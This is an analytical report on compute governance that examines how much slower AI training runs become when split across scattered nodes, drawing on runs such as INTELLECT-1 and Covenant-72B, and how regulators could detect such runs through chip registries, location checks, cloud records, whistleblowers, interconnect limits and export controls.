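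Smaller developers could not afford this design. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) estimates that the most prominent start-ups working on split training had raised around $145 million between them, about a third of the cost of Epoch AI's fibre network alone.

A rule has to count linked sites together to have much effect on the largest companies, as MIRI's treaty and the US export rule do. A minimum link speed would be a poor test of whether sites are linked, because the 2 to 5 gigabits per second that Google used is below every minimum that drafters have chosen so far. MIRI's treaty would still cover Google's run because it also counts chips that work together at any speed. Whether the sites train the same model is a safer test, though inspectors would find that harder to check than a cable.

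Large linked sites are hard to hide. Researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told the publication Transformer that fears of losing track of such sites are overstated, because only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for frontier models, even when they spread it over several locations. Governments could track these companies' chip purchases, and cloud firms already know which customers rent large amounts of computing power. Laying thousands of kilometres of fibre also takes permits and construction crews. Microsoft alone has signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion, according to Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis.

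Fibre is the weaker of these clues. TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils its first "AI superfactory"* reports that Microsoft reused older fibre for part of its network, which involves much less digging. Better training methods could also make most of the new cables unnecessary. If Decoupled DiLoCo worked for Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model, each link would need about 20 terabits per second instead of 6,000. One pair of fibres can carry 51 terabits per second, and a company could lease a pair in an existing cable. The company would still have to build 23 data centres, each drawing at least 300 megawatts.

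## How much slower training is on small pools joined over the internet

Large sites joined by their own fibre lose about 5% of their speed. Small pools of chips on ordinary internet connections lose much more, and waiting for the network is usually the smaller part of the loss. Training can be slower because chips sit idle while data travels, because the run needs more compute to produce an equally good model, or because the developer can't gather as many chips. Idle time and extra compute depend on the training method, while the number of chips depends on money and ownership.

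In the two best-documented runs, nodes reportedly spent 4% to 18% of their time waiting. How much extra compute scattered training needs is much less certain. Two published estimates imply that 34 nodes need 2 to 2.7 times as much compute as a single cluster, and that 625 nodes need 3.5 to 6.6 times as much.

### Waiting time in INTELLECT-1

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how Prime Intellect trained its 10-billion-parameter model on servers lent by thirty companies and individuals. Up to 14 nodes in five countries worked at once, each with eight H100s and a full copy of the model. With DiLoCo, each node did 100 local steps in about 38 minutes and then exchanged its changes to the model at 8 bits per number.

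The exchange took between one and seven minutes, depending on where the nodes were. These times fit the connection speeds, which ranged from 500 megabits to 4 gigabits per second. When 10 billion 8-bit numbers are sent round a ring, each link carries about 160 gigabits, which takes 40 seconds at the higher speed and over five minutes at the lower. Speeds also dropped without warning, so the software kept measuring them and rearranged the ring to avoid the slowest links.

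The chips spent 96% of their time computing when all nodes were in the United States, and 83% when nodes were on three continents. At 83%, the run took about 1.2 times as long as it would have without waiting. A new node also joined every few days, which added a little more time because the others stopped for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the model.

These were good connections. On a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second, the same exchange would take about 44 minutes, and the chips would spend less than half their time computing.

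Epoch AI calculates that if nodes compressed their data further, sending only a quarter of the numbers at 4 bits each, the same connections could handle a model eight times larger, which would take about 64 times the compute to train. Exchanging data while the chips compute could allow another doubling in size. Together, these changes would permit a training run of about 1.5e25 FLOP with a model of 160 billion parameters. The calculation is somewhat optimistic because a node that sends only some of its numbers also has to send their positions.

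### Waiting time in Covenant-72B

The start-up Covenant AI has since trained a much larger model in this way. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters, trained on 1.1 trillion tokens using about 4.8e23 FLOP. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join, and a cryptocurrency network called Bittensor rewarded participants for useful work. At least 70 took part over the whole run.

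Each node did 30 local steps in a fixed window of 20 minutes. The exchange then took 70 seconds on average, which left 94.5% of the time for computing. For INTELLECT-1 with 14 nodes, Lidin and colleagues put the exchange at 8.3 minutes, slightly above the range its developers gave, and the share of time left for computing at 82%.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion |
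| Total FLOP | 6e22 | 4.8e23 |
| Nodes at once | Up to 14 | Up to 20, on average 16.9 |
| Local steps between exchanges | 100 | 30 |
| Computing time per round | 38 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Exchange | 1 to 8.3 minutes | 70 seconds |
| Share of time for computing | 82% to 96% | 94.5% |

Covenant-72B's exchange was short because each node sent only the 64 largest changes from every block of 4,096 numbers, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This comes to about 16 gigabits for the whole model, 146 times less than sending every number at 32 bits.

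But the reported connection speeds are too low for the reported time of 70 seconds. The nodes pick different parameters, so with 20 nodes, each must download the other 19 nodes' selections, or about 300 gigabits. Lidin and colleagues assume a node downloads at no more than 500 megabits per second, and at that speed the download alone takes ten minutes. Finishing in 70 seconds requires about 4 gigabits per second. Perhaps the limit applied to each of a node's eight chips, or the unit should have been megabytes. If the limit is correct as stated, the chips were computing for at most two-thirds of the time.

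The download also grows with the number of nodes. If most of the 70 seconds went into downloading, 100 nodes with the same connections would need about six minutes per exchange, and the share of time spent computing would fall to 77%. A method that works well with 20 nodes may therefore work poorly with several hundred.

The 94.5% also doesn't measure how fast the chips worked during the 20 minutes. Each node processed about 12 million tokens in that time, about 24% of the maximum speed of eight B200s at 16-bit precision. INTELLECT-1's H100s ran at about 43% of their maximum between exchanges. At Covenant-72B's pace, training on 1.1 trillion tokens takes about 80 days. The same number of chips in one cluster, at 40% utilisation, would take about 45 days. Most of this difference comes from how the software used the chips, and a better-tuned scattered run could probably eliminate much of it.

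Letting strangers take part also wasted computing. On average, 24.4 nodes submitted changes in each round, but the system used only 16.9. It tested whether each submission improved the model and rejected those that looked copied or careless. It also kept a few nodes in reserve to replace any that dropped out. Up to 30% of the computing was wasted, or less if some of the rejected submissions involved little real work. A company that owned all the nodes could avoid most of this waste.

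### How good the resulting models were

Lidin and colleagues tested both models against others trained in ordinary clusters. The table gives each model's percentage of correct answers and its total FLOP, calculated from its parameters and tokens.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Llama 2 7B | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained over | Internet | Cluster | Internet | Cluster | Cluster |
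| Total FLOP | 6e22 | 8e22 | 4.8e23 | 5.5e23 | 8.4e23 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 44.8 | 45.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 70.3 | 76.2 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 32.7 | 41.7 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| Average of seven tests | 57.7 | 61.3 | 69.6 | 69.3 | 71.3 |

INTELLECT-1 scored below Llama 2 7B, a Meta model from 2023, on all seven tests. Llama 2 7B was trained with about 1.4 times as much compute, which may explain part of the gap. Epoch AI places INTELLECT-1 roughly level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from about the same time that was trained with a similar amount of compute.

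Covenant-72B did better, matching K2, an open model of similar size and compute, and coming close to Llama 2 70B with a little over half the compute. In small experiments, Lidin and colleagues also found that their method did better on some of these tests than ordinary training on the same data.

The comparison with Llama 2 is still weak evidence that scattering the computers made training no less efficient. Covenant-72B was trained on newer text, and its last 14 billion tokens included selected code, mathematics and instructions. Training methods have also improved so much that a model trained on a cluster in 2026 with Covenant-72B's compute should easily beat a 2023 model. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons are not fully controlled.

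Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that the start-up Nous Research trained over the internet, took nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but averaged only 49. It scored 24.2 on the exam questions, where guessing gives 25. Nous used a different method, in which the computers compress the data they exchange but exchange it at every step. Lidin and colleagues tested a version from the project's first run, so the low scores may reflect an unfinished or faulty run more than the method.

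### Runs since Covenant-72B

Pluralis trained a smaller model on much weaker machines. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-day run that trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, using about 2.6e22 FLOP. Outsiders contributed 330 nodes, most of them consumer graphics cards on internet connections. Pluralis divided the model into a pipeline of seven stages, and the nodes averaged a small part of each stage's parameters while they kept computing.

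The network processed tokens at 63% of the speed of an H100 cluster with the same theoretical computing power, so it would need about 1.6 times as much computing power to match the cluster's speed. Its chips did useful arithmetic at about 22% of their maximum speed, compared with 34% in the cluster. The model's final loss was close to that of a centrally trained reference model.

The 63% is more informative than the share of time spent computing because it also includes losses from unequal machines and from nodes joining and leaving (669 joins and 607 departures, counting repeated visits). However, the network was small, processing 170,000 tokens per second, about as many as 26 H100s would in a data centre.

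0G Labs (2026) claims a larger run than Covenant-72B. It says it trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025 over ordinary connections of 1 gigabit per second. This appears to be Qi and colleagues' short experiment, which used artificially slowed links in one place. 0G Labs said in March 2026 that it had begun training the model again in public. For now, Covenant-72B seems to be the largest internet pretraining run with published results, and it used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute.

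### Waiting time in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can avoid most of this waiting, since nodes can work with a slightly old copy of the model. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) claims "no communication overhead" for a run that improved an existing model, QwQ-32B. More than 800 nodes took part, according to Epoch AI, and worked on mathematics and programming tasks.

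A trusted group of central machines sent each new version of the model to relay servers, which passed it to the nodes in pieces while they kept working. The relays stored only the last five versions, and the software usually threw away attempts made with older ones. Each node also had to prove that it had used the right model, which slowed the node by about 1%. Checking a proof was up to 100 times faster than producing the attempt.

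The claim covers only time lost to communication. Even when no chip sits idle, attempts waste compute if they are discarded or if they teach the model less because they came from an old copy. Still, the losses are probably much smaller than in pretraining, since the nodes never have to merge separate copies of the model. Prime Intellect ran its next, larger project, INTELLECT-3, in a single cluster, so the company evidently still saw advantages in using one.

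### Measuring the extra compute

Developers can time an exchange directly, but to measure how much learning they lose, they have to train the same model both ways, which is too expensive for large models. In the most systematic comparison, Charles and colleagues at Google trained seven sizes of model, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, on one, two, four and eight nodes, with 30 local steps between exchanges. They used about 20 tokens per parameter. For every combination, they tried many learning rates and batch sizes and kept the best result. They then predicted the best settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters and trained those models on up to four nodes.

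The results are differences in loss, which have to be converted into compute. On the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted for a single node, loss falls with the number of parameters to the power of 0.096. A model with twice the parameters also gets twice the text and takes four times the compute, so loss falls with compute to the power of only 0.048. To make up for a higher loss, a developer therefore needs:

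**extra compute = (loss with several nodes ÷ loss with one node)^21**

| Parameters | Loss, one node | Loss, eight nodes | Compute needed with eight nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.482 | 3.621 | 2.3 times |
| 180 million | 2.943 | 3.019 | 1.7 times |
| 550 million | 2.645 | 2.698 | 1.5 times |
| 2.4 billion | 2.317 | 2.351 | 1.4 times |

For a fair comparison, the single node in this table also uses DiLoCo's second update rule. Converted in the same way, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues' results for eight nodes and 100 local steps come to roughly 1.4 to 1.6 times the compute for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so the two groups broadly agree.

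Splitting training across nodes clearly hurts larger models less, but it is unclear whether the harm eventually disappears. The 10-billion-parameter model did as well with two nodes as with one. With four, its loss was 0.5% higher, which takes about 10% more compute to make up. That gap was almost the same at 4 billion parameters, so it had nearly stopped shrinking as models grew.

The fitted curves imply that four nodes should overtake ordinary data-parallel training somewhere between 2 and 7 billion parameters, but at 10 billion, four nodes were still 0.3% worse. The settings for the largest models were predictions, so better settings might have closed the gap. The study included no eight-node runs above 2.4 billion parameters.

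Splitting training across eight nodes also made the best batch size about twice as large as with one node, so training needed about half as many sequential updates. A developer with plenty of chips could use this to finish sooner, but would use more total compute.

### Epoch AI's rule

Epoch AI reads these results as showing that eight nodes need 1.5 times the compute of one. It then assumes that every further eightfold increase multiplies the compute by 1.5 again:

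**extra compute = 1.5^(log₈ of the number of nodes)**

This gives 2.25 times for 64 nodes and about 6 times for 10,000. Epoch AI presents the 10,000-node figure as a naive estimate and considers the increase significant but bearable, because a developer could train for longer or find more chips.

The rule does not account for model size. With eight nodes, the measured slowdown ranged from 2.3 times for the smallest models to 1.4 times for the largest tested with that many nodes, and the rule's figure of 1.5 falls between the two. If the slowdown keeps shrinking as models grow, the rule overstates it for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

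Charles and colleagues fitted a formula to all their results at once, and it gives somewhat higher figures than Epoch AI's rule. In the formula, loss rises with the number of nodes to the power of 0.0116. Offsetting that rise takes 1.6 times the compute for eight nodes and almost 9 times for 10,000. When extended to thousands of nodes, the two estimates differ by nearly half, even though they are based on the same experiments.

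### MIRI's model

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, built a more detailed model for MIRI. It calculates the efficiency factor as a product of penalties:

**efficiency factor = interval × compression × divergence × activations**

Each penalty is a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means no loss.

- The interval penalty covers the harm from training alone between exchanges. It equals 1 − a × log₁₀(local steps), where *a* is smaller for larger models. For a model with 250 billion parameters, *a* is about 0.05, so 50 local steps give 0.91.
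- The compression penalty is 0.99 when nodes compress their changes 150-fold. Rahman bases this on Covenant-72B.
- The divergence penalty covers the harm from averaging many copies that have learned from different text. It ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15 and usually matters most.
- The activation penalty applies only if developers split the model itself between nodes and compress the numbers that pass between its layers.

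Rahman compares the divergence problem to two copies of the model descending parallel valleys. Each copy reaches low ground, but their average may lie on the hill between the valleys.

The resulting efficiency factor is about 0.80 for 2 nodes, 0.37 for 34 and 0.15 for 625. Rahman estimates that a scattered run over 100-megabit-per-second connections costs about three times as much as an equivalent 1e25 FLOP run in one cluster. This is close to the 2.7 times implied by the factor for 34 nodes (1 ÷ 0.37).

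Hardware cost in this model depends heavily on connection speed. At 1 gigabit per second, the nodes can exchange data every 2 steps instead of every 19, and the cheapest arrangement has 16 nodes and a factor of 0.82. The hardware then costs less than half as much as at 100 megabits per second. At 10 megabits per second, it costs about 90 times as much as at 100. Signal delay hardly matters, because it is far shorter than the time needed to send the data.

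A separate penalty applies when the model is too small for its training data. Every DiLoCo node holds the whole model, so adding nodes lets the run process more text but doesn't allow a larger model. The ideal amount of text is about 20 tokens per parameter. In Rahman's examples, 34 small nodes train on 7 times that amount, with a penalty factor of 0.63, and 625 nodes train on 26 times that amount, with a factor of 0.32.

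This second penalty depends on how much memory each node has, so it would be smaller under a rule that allowed larger pools. Rahman considers the penalty too harsh for moderate cases, because developers often choose to train small models on a lot of text to get a model that is cheaper to run. But most of the loss is probably real when a model is trained on 26 times the ideal amount of text.

### Comparing the estimates

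The next table shows how much compute a split run needs, as a multiple of what one cluster would need for the same result.

| Nodes | Epoch AI's rule | Formula by Charles and colleagues | MIRI's efficiency factor | MIRI, including models that are too small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 34 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| 625 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 20 |

MIRI's efficiency factor implies a greater loss of efficiency than Epoch AI's rule, mainly because its divergence penalty grows faster as nodes are added. The penalties for compression and for 19 local steps explain little of the difference. Without them, MIRI's figure for 625 nodes would still be about 6.1.

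MIRI's model looks too pessimistic in the range researchers have tested. It estimates that training a 91-billion-parameter AI model on two nodes takes 1.3 times the compute, but Charles and colleagues found no loss from using two nodes instead of one at 10 billion parameters. Its estimate for a 160-billion-parameter AI model on seven nodes is 1.7 times, although eight nodes needed only 1.4 times at 2.4 billion parameters, and larger AI models should lose less. Rahman says the MIRI model's extrapolations generally err towards worse performance.

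Neither estimate has much support at 625 nodes. Rahman fitted the penalties to experiments with at most 16 nodes and 16 billion parameters, so 625 nodes is 39 times the largest number tested. Epoch AI's rule starts from eight nodes, so applying it to 625 nodes is a 78-fold extrapolation, and applying it to 10,000 is a 1,250-fold one. At 34 nodes both estimates are much closer to the evidence, and a two- to threefold slowdown is a reasonable guess if the nodes are large enough for the model.

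Covenant-72B does little to settle how much slower this kind of training is, though Rahman takes its results as support for MIRI's model. The run had no more than 20 nodes at a time, and nobody trained the same model on the same text in one cluster for comparison. A controlled test with even 50 or 100 nodes and a few billion parameters would be more useful than another record-size run.

New methods may also reduce the slowdown. In *SPICE* (2026), each node sends fewer numbers to more of the other nodes and later corrects for what it left out. When bandwidth was limited, this trained better models than sending more numbers to fewer nodes, and limited the loss of quality as the number of nodes grew.

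### What the estimates mean for a large run

The two kinds of slowdown multiply. The table is based on the 5e26 FLOP run that takes 116 days on 100,000 H100s in one cluster. The same chips are split into equal nodes and are assumed to spend 5.5% of their time waiting, as Covenant-72B's chips reportedly did.

| Arrangement | Epoch AI's rule | MIRI's efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|
| 34 nodes of about 2,900 H100s | 8 months | 11 months |
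| 625 nodes of 160 H100s | 14 months | 2.2 years |

The waiting time assumed in the second row is optimistic. If 625 nodes exchanged data the way Covenant-72B's nodes did, each would have to download changes from the 624 others, so they would need much faster connections or a different way of exchanging data.

Nodes of 160 H100s would also be somewhat small for this run. At 16 bytes per parameter, each node has enough memory for a model with 800 billion parameters, but the ideal size for 5e26 FLOP is about 2 trillion. The developer would have to train the smaller model on about 6.5 times as much text as is ideal for its size. MIRI uses an efficiency factor of 0.63 for a similar case, which would lengthen training from 14 months to almost two years, or from 2.2 years to about three and a half.

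## How large deployments of AI chips can be monitored

Whoever enforces a limit on clusters has to find out how known AI chips are being used and whether anyone is using unknown ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls these declared and undeclared uses of computing power. Splitting a training run across small nodes matters mainly for undeclared chips. Enforcers can spot a large data centre from the air, but they have to find small nodes through sales records, payments, inspections and whistleblowers. Some of these methods work better when there are more nodes.

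Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification in a working paper for the research institute RAND. One layer uses security features built into the chips. Two use devices attached to the chips, namely network taps, which intercept the data that chips exchange, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence services. They think each layer could verify compliance alone if governments built it fully. They expect the layers that rely on people to be ready soonest, and they warn that states could probably get around the technical ones until researchers solve a long list of problems. They only consider rules on thousands of chips running for months, so their conclusions may not apply to a single node of 16 chips.

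| What inspectors look at | Method | Available today? | Use against small nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Satellite and infrared images, power records | Yes | Very little |
| Chip | Registry of owners and locations | Only sales records | Good for registered chips |
| Chip | Location checks by signal delay | Not on most chips | Some |
| Chip | Time-limited licences | No | Good if built in |
| Customer | Identity checks and billing records at cloud firms | Partly | Only for rented chips |
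| People | Whistleblower rewards, inspections | Yes, in other fields | Better with more nodes |
| Money | Audits of large purchases | Yes | Better for larger runs |

### The site

Satellite images show a data centre's buildings, cooling equipment and substations. Infrared images show its heat, since almost all the electricity that chips use ends up as heat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates monitoring and enforcement methods on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Power monitoring gets the top rating for detecting large groups of chips. It gets the next rating down for recognising AI training, because climate models and other heavy computing also use a lot of power. According to Ansari, no published study has measured how often power monitoring would wrongly flag other work as training.

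Power use also gives only a rough idea of how many chips a site has, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt and few sites run at full power all the time. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to their six layers.

These methods don't help much with small nodes. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws more than 100 megawatts, while two servers with 16 H100s between them draw about 20 kilowatts. Rahman considers nodes below MIRI's limit undetectable from their heat or electricity use. Complete training runs can also draw little power. BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, used an average of 150 kilowatts during training.

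### The chip

The records of TSMC and a few chip designers show how many leading AI chips exist, but not where a chip is after its first buyer sells or moves it. A registry would require owners to report every chip they buy, transfer or scrap, as MIRI's treaty would. Rahman considers a registry especially effective against scattered training, because a scattered run needs more chips than a centralized one to get the same result in the same time. With 34 nodes, it needs roughly two to three times as many, and a developer would have to keep all of them off the registry.

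The main difficulty is chips sold before the registry starts. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and 100,000 of them in one cluster could complete a run of Grok 4's size in 116 days. A registry that missed 1% of the stock could miss enough chips for such a run. If the stock keeps tripling every year, chips made after the registry starts will make up two-thirds of the total after one year and eight-ninths after two. But the older chips will still exist, and developers can combine them with newer ones in one run.

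**Location checks** use the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply takes. A reply within 13 milliseconds means the chip is less than 2,000 km away. If the server is in Singapore, such a reply proves the chip is not in any large Chinese city.

Signals travel more slowly in fibre and rarely take the shortest route, so the true distance is usually much smaller than the limit. One extra millisecond of delay looks like another 100 km of fibre. Location checks can therefore show that a chip has not left a region, but not which building it is in, so they are more useful for detecting smuggling than for finding a small node inside a country. Rahman is more hopeful and expects that authorities could find nodes from their chips' reported locations.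 It would also be a warning if many chips suddenly stopped reporting.

**Time-limited licences** would make a chip stop working unless an authority regularly renewed its permission. An owner who hid a chip could not use it after its licence expired, even in a small node. The authority would also gain the power to switch off other people's computers. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any such step.

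A licence could also cover a fixed number of operations, which the chip would count. One design puts 10,000 small security circuits on each chip, each with up to 40,000 transistors. The total is at most 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of those in an H100. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and they would not stop an owner from falsifying the numbers.

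According to Rahman, today's chips lack location checks and licences, and owners could add these features only to chips whose firmware already supports them. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop counters that owners can't tamper with. Getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years. If work had started in early 2026, the counters would become widespread sometime between late 2031 and 2034.

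### The customer

To bill customers, cloud firms have to record which chips each customer used and for how long, and many firms also record power use and network traffic. Ansari gives these records the top feasibility rating. A firm could add up each customer's chip-hours and alert a regulator when the total approaches a limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. At 16-bit precision and 50% utilisation, reaching the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million H100-hours, so a firm might send a first warning at 1.4 million.

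Inspectors can also use software to try to recognise training from power use, network traffic and chip activity. In one set of tests, the software was right 95% of the time. That may not be enough when large training runs are rare. If a cloud firm has 10,000 jobs, ten of them large training runs, and the software wrongly flags 5% of the others, inspectors get about 500 false alarms. Nobody has systematically tested how accurate the software is when customers try to disguise their training runs.

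Identity checks are harder to organise across the industry than at one firm. President Biden's 2023 order called for US cloud firms to check foreign customers, but a customer can rent from several firms in several countries, and each firm sees only its own share of the customer's computing. Monitoring is also less accurate when a training run is split between providers. Cloud firms have no records of chips that a developer owns and runs itself, which MIRI's limit of 16 H100s is meant to cover.

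### People, inspections and money

A data centre with 10,000 H100s needs one building, one large power connection and a small staff. The same chips split into 625 nodes of 16 need 625 sites, each with power, cooling and an internet connection. Someone has to order the servers, deliver and install them at every site, and replace broken parts. Scattering the chips removes the one site a satellite could find, but it requires many more leases, purchases and employees.

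Suppose each node has a 1% chance per year of coming to inspectors' attention through a tip, a bill or an accident. The chance that inspectors notice at least one node within a year is then 29% with 34 nodes and 99.8% with 625. The 1% is invented, and the nodes' chances would not be independent, but the example shows why more nodes mean more risk of detection. A scattered run also takes longer, which gives inspectors more time. MIRI's memory limit forces an evader to use about five times as many nodes, which makes every method that relies on people more effective.

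Inspectors who find one node still have to connect it to the others. Rahman expects that records or equipment at a single node could reveal the wider operation. Some training methods keep working when nodes drop out, so Rahman recommends inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time.

Rewards could encourage staff to report unauthorised training. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty and protects them against retaliation. Its programme has recovered billions of dollars. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which had passed the US Senate by May 2026, would offer similar rewards to people who report illegal chip exports. A programme for unauthorised training would need no new hardware and could start with the chips already in use.

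The closest precedent for short-notice inspections is in nuclear arms control. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections a year each, and inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Rahman, citing a 2024 paper by Akash Wasil and colleagues, wrongly says the two countries carried out 18 a year from 2011 to 2022. The treaty shows that rivals can accept inspections of their most sensitive sites, but that access can end suddenly.

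Financial investigators look for hardware purchases. Rahman estimates that a training run of Llama 3.1 405B's size would take about $441 million of hardware if no node exceeded MIRI's speed limit. A private company in a market economy could hardly spend that much unnoticed, even in small orders, because banks and auditors already look for payments that customers have split to avoid reporting. But the smallest training run that MIRI's treaty bans, at 1e24 FLOP, would take only about $1.6 million of hardware, which would not stand out.

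Rahman rates how well the recommended measures would work against private actors and against governments:

| Measure | Private actors | Governments | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |

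Watching internet traffic for signs of training gets a "very low" rating against both. All these ratings are one researcher's judgement, not test results. The registry's rating also depends on chips having location checks, which most don't have.

Whistleblower programmes, otherwise rated high, are rated low against governments because a foreign programme can do little to reach or protect people inside a state project. A government also controls its own power meters, customs records and company registers, so other countries would have to rely on inspections, their own intelligence services and sales records from abroad. These limits matter a great deal for a treaty between the United States and China, because each would mainly worry about the other's government.

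### Limits on the links inside registered clusters

Once inspectors have found a cluster, they need to know what it does. They could read the data that passes between its chips, but this might expose trade secrets. A simpler method, which MIRI's treaty allows, is to slow the links between the cluster's nodes enough that the chips can't train a large model together but can still do inference. This would affect only registered clusters, unlike a general cap on bandwidth.

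Nodes that train a model together have to exchange gradients, while a node that does inference only receives requests and sends back answers. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. If its nodes exchange 16-bit gradients every ten seconds, each node's incoming and outgoing traffic totals about 270 gigabytes per second. A node of 72 chips that answers text requests at full speed needs about 1.4 megabytes per second, almost 200,000 times less.

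Sarbakysh and Moskvin used software to measure the traffic between two nodes with two A100 chips each. Training produced about 1 gigabyte per second, roughly 100,000 times as much as inference, which produced about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation came closest to training, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second, but training in the same comparison used 2 to 3 gigabytes per second, thousands of times more.

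One proposal would limit communication between nodes to 1 to 10 megabits per second. The researchers tested a limit of 1 megabyte (8 megabits) per second. One ordinary training run exchanged more than 10 terabytes of data, which takes about an hour and a half at 2 gigabytes per second but would take 116 days at the tested limit. The researchers also tried DiLoCo, a low-communication training method, and their software detected it.

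The right limit would depend on the node's size and use. A limit of 1 megabit per second would have been too low for the image generator, and even 10 would be slightly too low for the 72-chip node in the DeepSeek-R1 example. Sarbakysh and Moskvin would let owners negotiate a higher limit if they can show they need it.

Loading a model under a bandwidth limit is another problem, because all of its parameters have to be transferred. At 1 megabyte per second, loading DeepSeek-R1 at 8 bits per parameter would take nearly eight days. Inspectors could allow occasional bursts of faster transfer or have a trusted server check each model before it enters the cluster.

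The limit also does not prevent training inside a single node. Large models need dozens of closely linked chips even for inference, so the rule has to allow fast links within each node. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips has about 170 H100-equivalents. At 16-bit precision and 50% utilisation, one rack could reach 1e24 FLOP, where MIRI's ban begins, in about four and a half months without sending gradients to any other rack. A limit on links would therefore need to be combined with another check on what each rack is doing.

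Reinforcement learning may be a more serious gap, since most of its computation is inference. Methods that adjust only a small part of a model's parameters also need less traffic between nodes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test either case, and they warn that better methods for distributed training might eventually stay under the limit. Inspectors also can't use the limit to tell which model a cluster is running.

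A few engineers could install Sarbakysh and Moskvin's software on existing machines within weeks, and it records only how much data moves, not what the data contains. But it runs on the owner's computers, so the owner could easily falsify the results. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it unfit for real use in this form and want secure hardware and tests by people who try to defeat it. They used only four chips and small models, and left out experiments and scientific computing, which take up part of a real cluster's time. Their test shows that a limit can separate ordinary training from ordinary inference, and that a first version is cheap to build. It is still unknown whether the software would work against a company or government that wanted to cheat.

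### Export controls as a practical test

The United States has tried for years to control where AI chips go after their sale. Its experience is evidence of how well governments can track chips, though export officials have far fewer powers than inspectors would have under MIRI's treaty.

Chinese companies can't legally buy the most advanced chips without a licence, but many rent them abroad. ChinaTalk estimated in November 2026 that rented chips outside China provide about a fifth of the country's AI computing power. Among chips suitable for training the most advanced models, the share is about a third, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents. In April, before building a new model, ChinaTalk had put the overall share at more than a third. It calls its numbers illustrative, and the large revision suggests that outsiders know the true share only roughly.

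It is much easier to find a large data centre than to identify the customers using it. About 94% of the computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites outside China linked to Chinese tenants is in three data centres in Johor, Malaysia. But ChinaTalk has to infer who the tenants are from clues such as company accounts.

The US rule of November 2026 is meant to obtain this information through the supply chain. A company that sells advanced chips to a foreign data centre must ask whether the centre's customers are Chinese. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a refusal to answer is a warning sign that the seller must resolve. Data centres that already provide Chinese companies with more computing power than the rule allows have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

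Firms that don't comply may lose access to future chips, but the chips they already have will keep working. The threat is therefore strongest against firms that want to grow. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter export controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

Officials can also learn from licence applications how many chips companies want and where. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned the applications without a decision.

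The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. BIS used to advise that export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, and WilmerHale notes that the agency had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. BIS now says that supplying chips abroad for Chinese customers to rent has been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review. A data centre that relied on the older advice might contest that claim in court.

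ChinaTalk also doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. It estimates that stopping a tenth of China's rented computing power would put China's supply for advanced training a little more than a month further behind by the end of 2028, and that stopping half would put it five or six months further behind.

**Megaspeed**, a Singapore company, rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. It has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, which would pay for roughly 240,000 H100s at 2025 prices. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* reports that US officials began investigating the company in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its sales records, and the next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. US agents and Singapore police later inspected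 the company.

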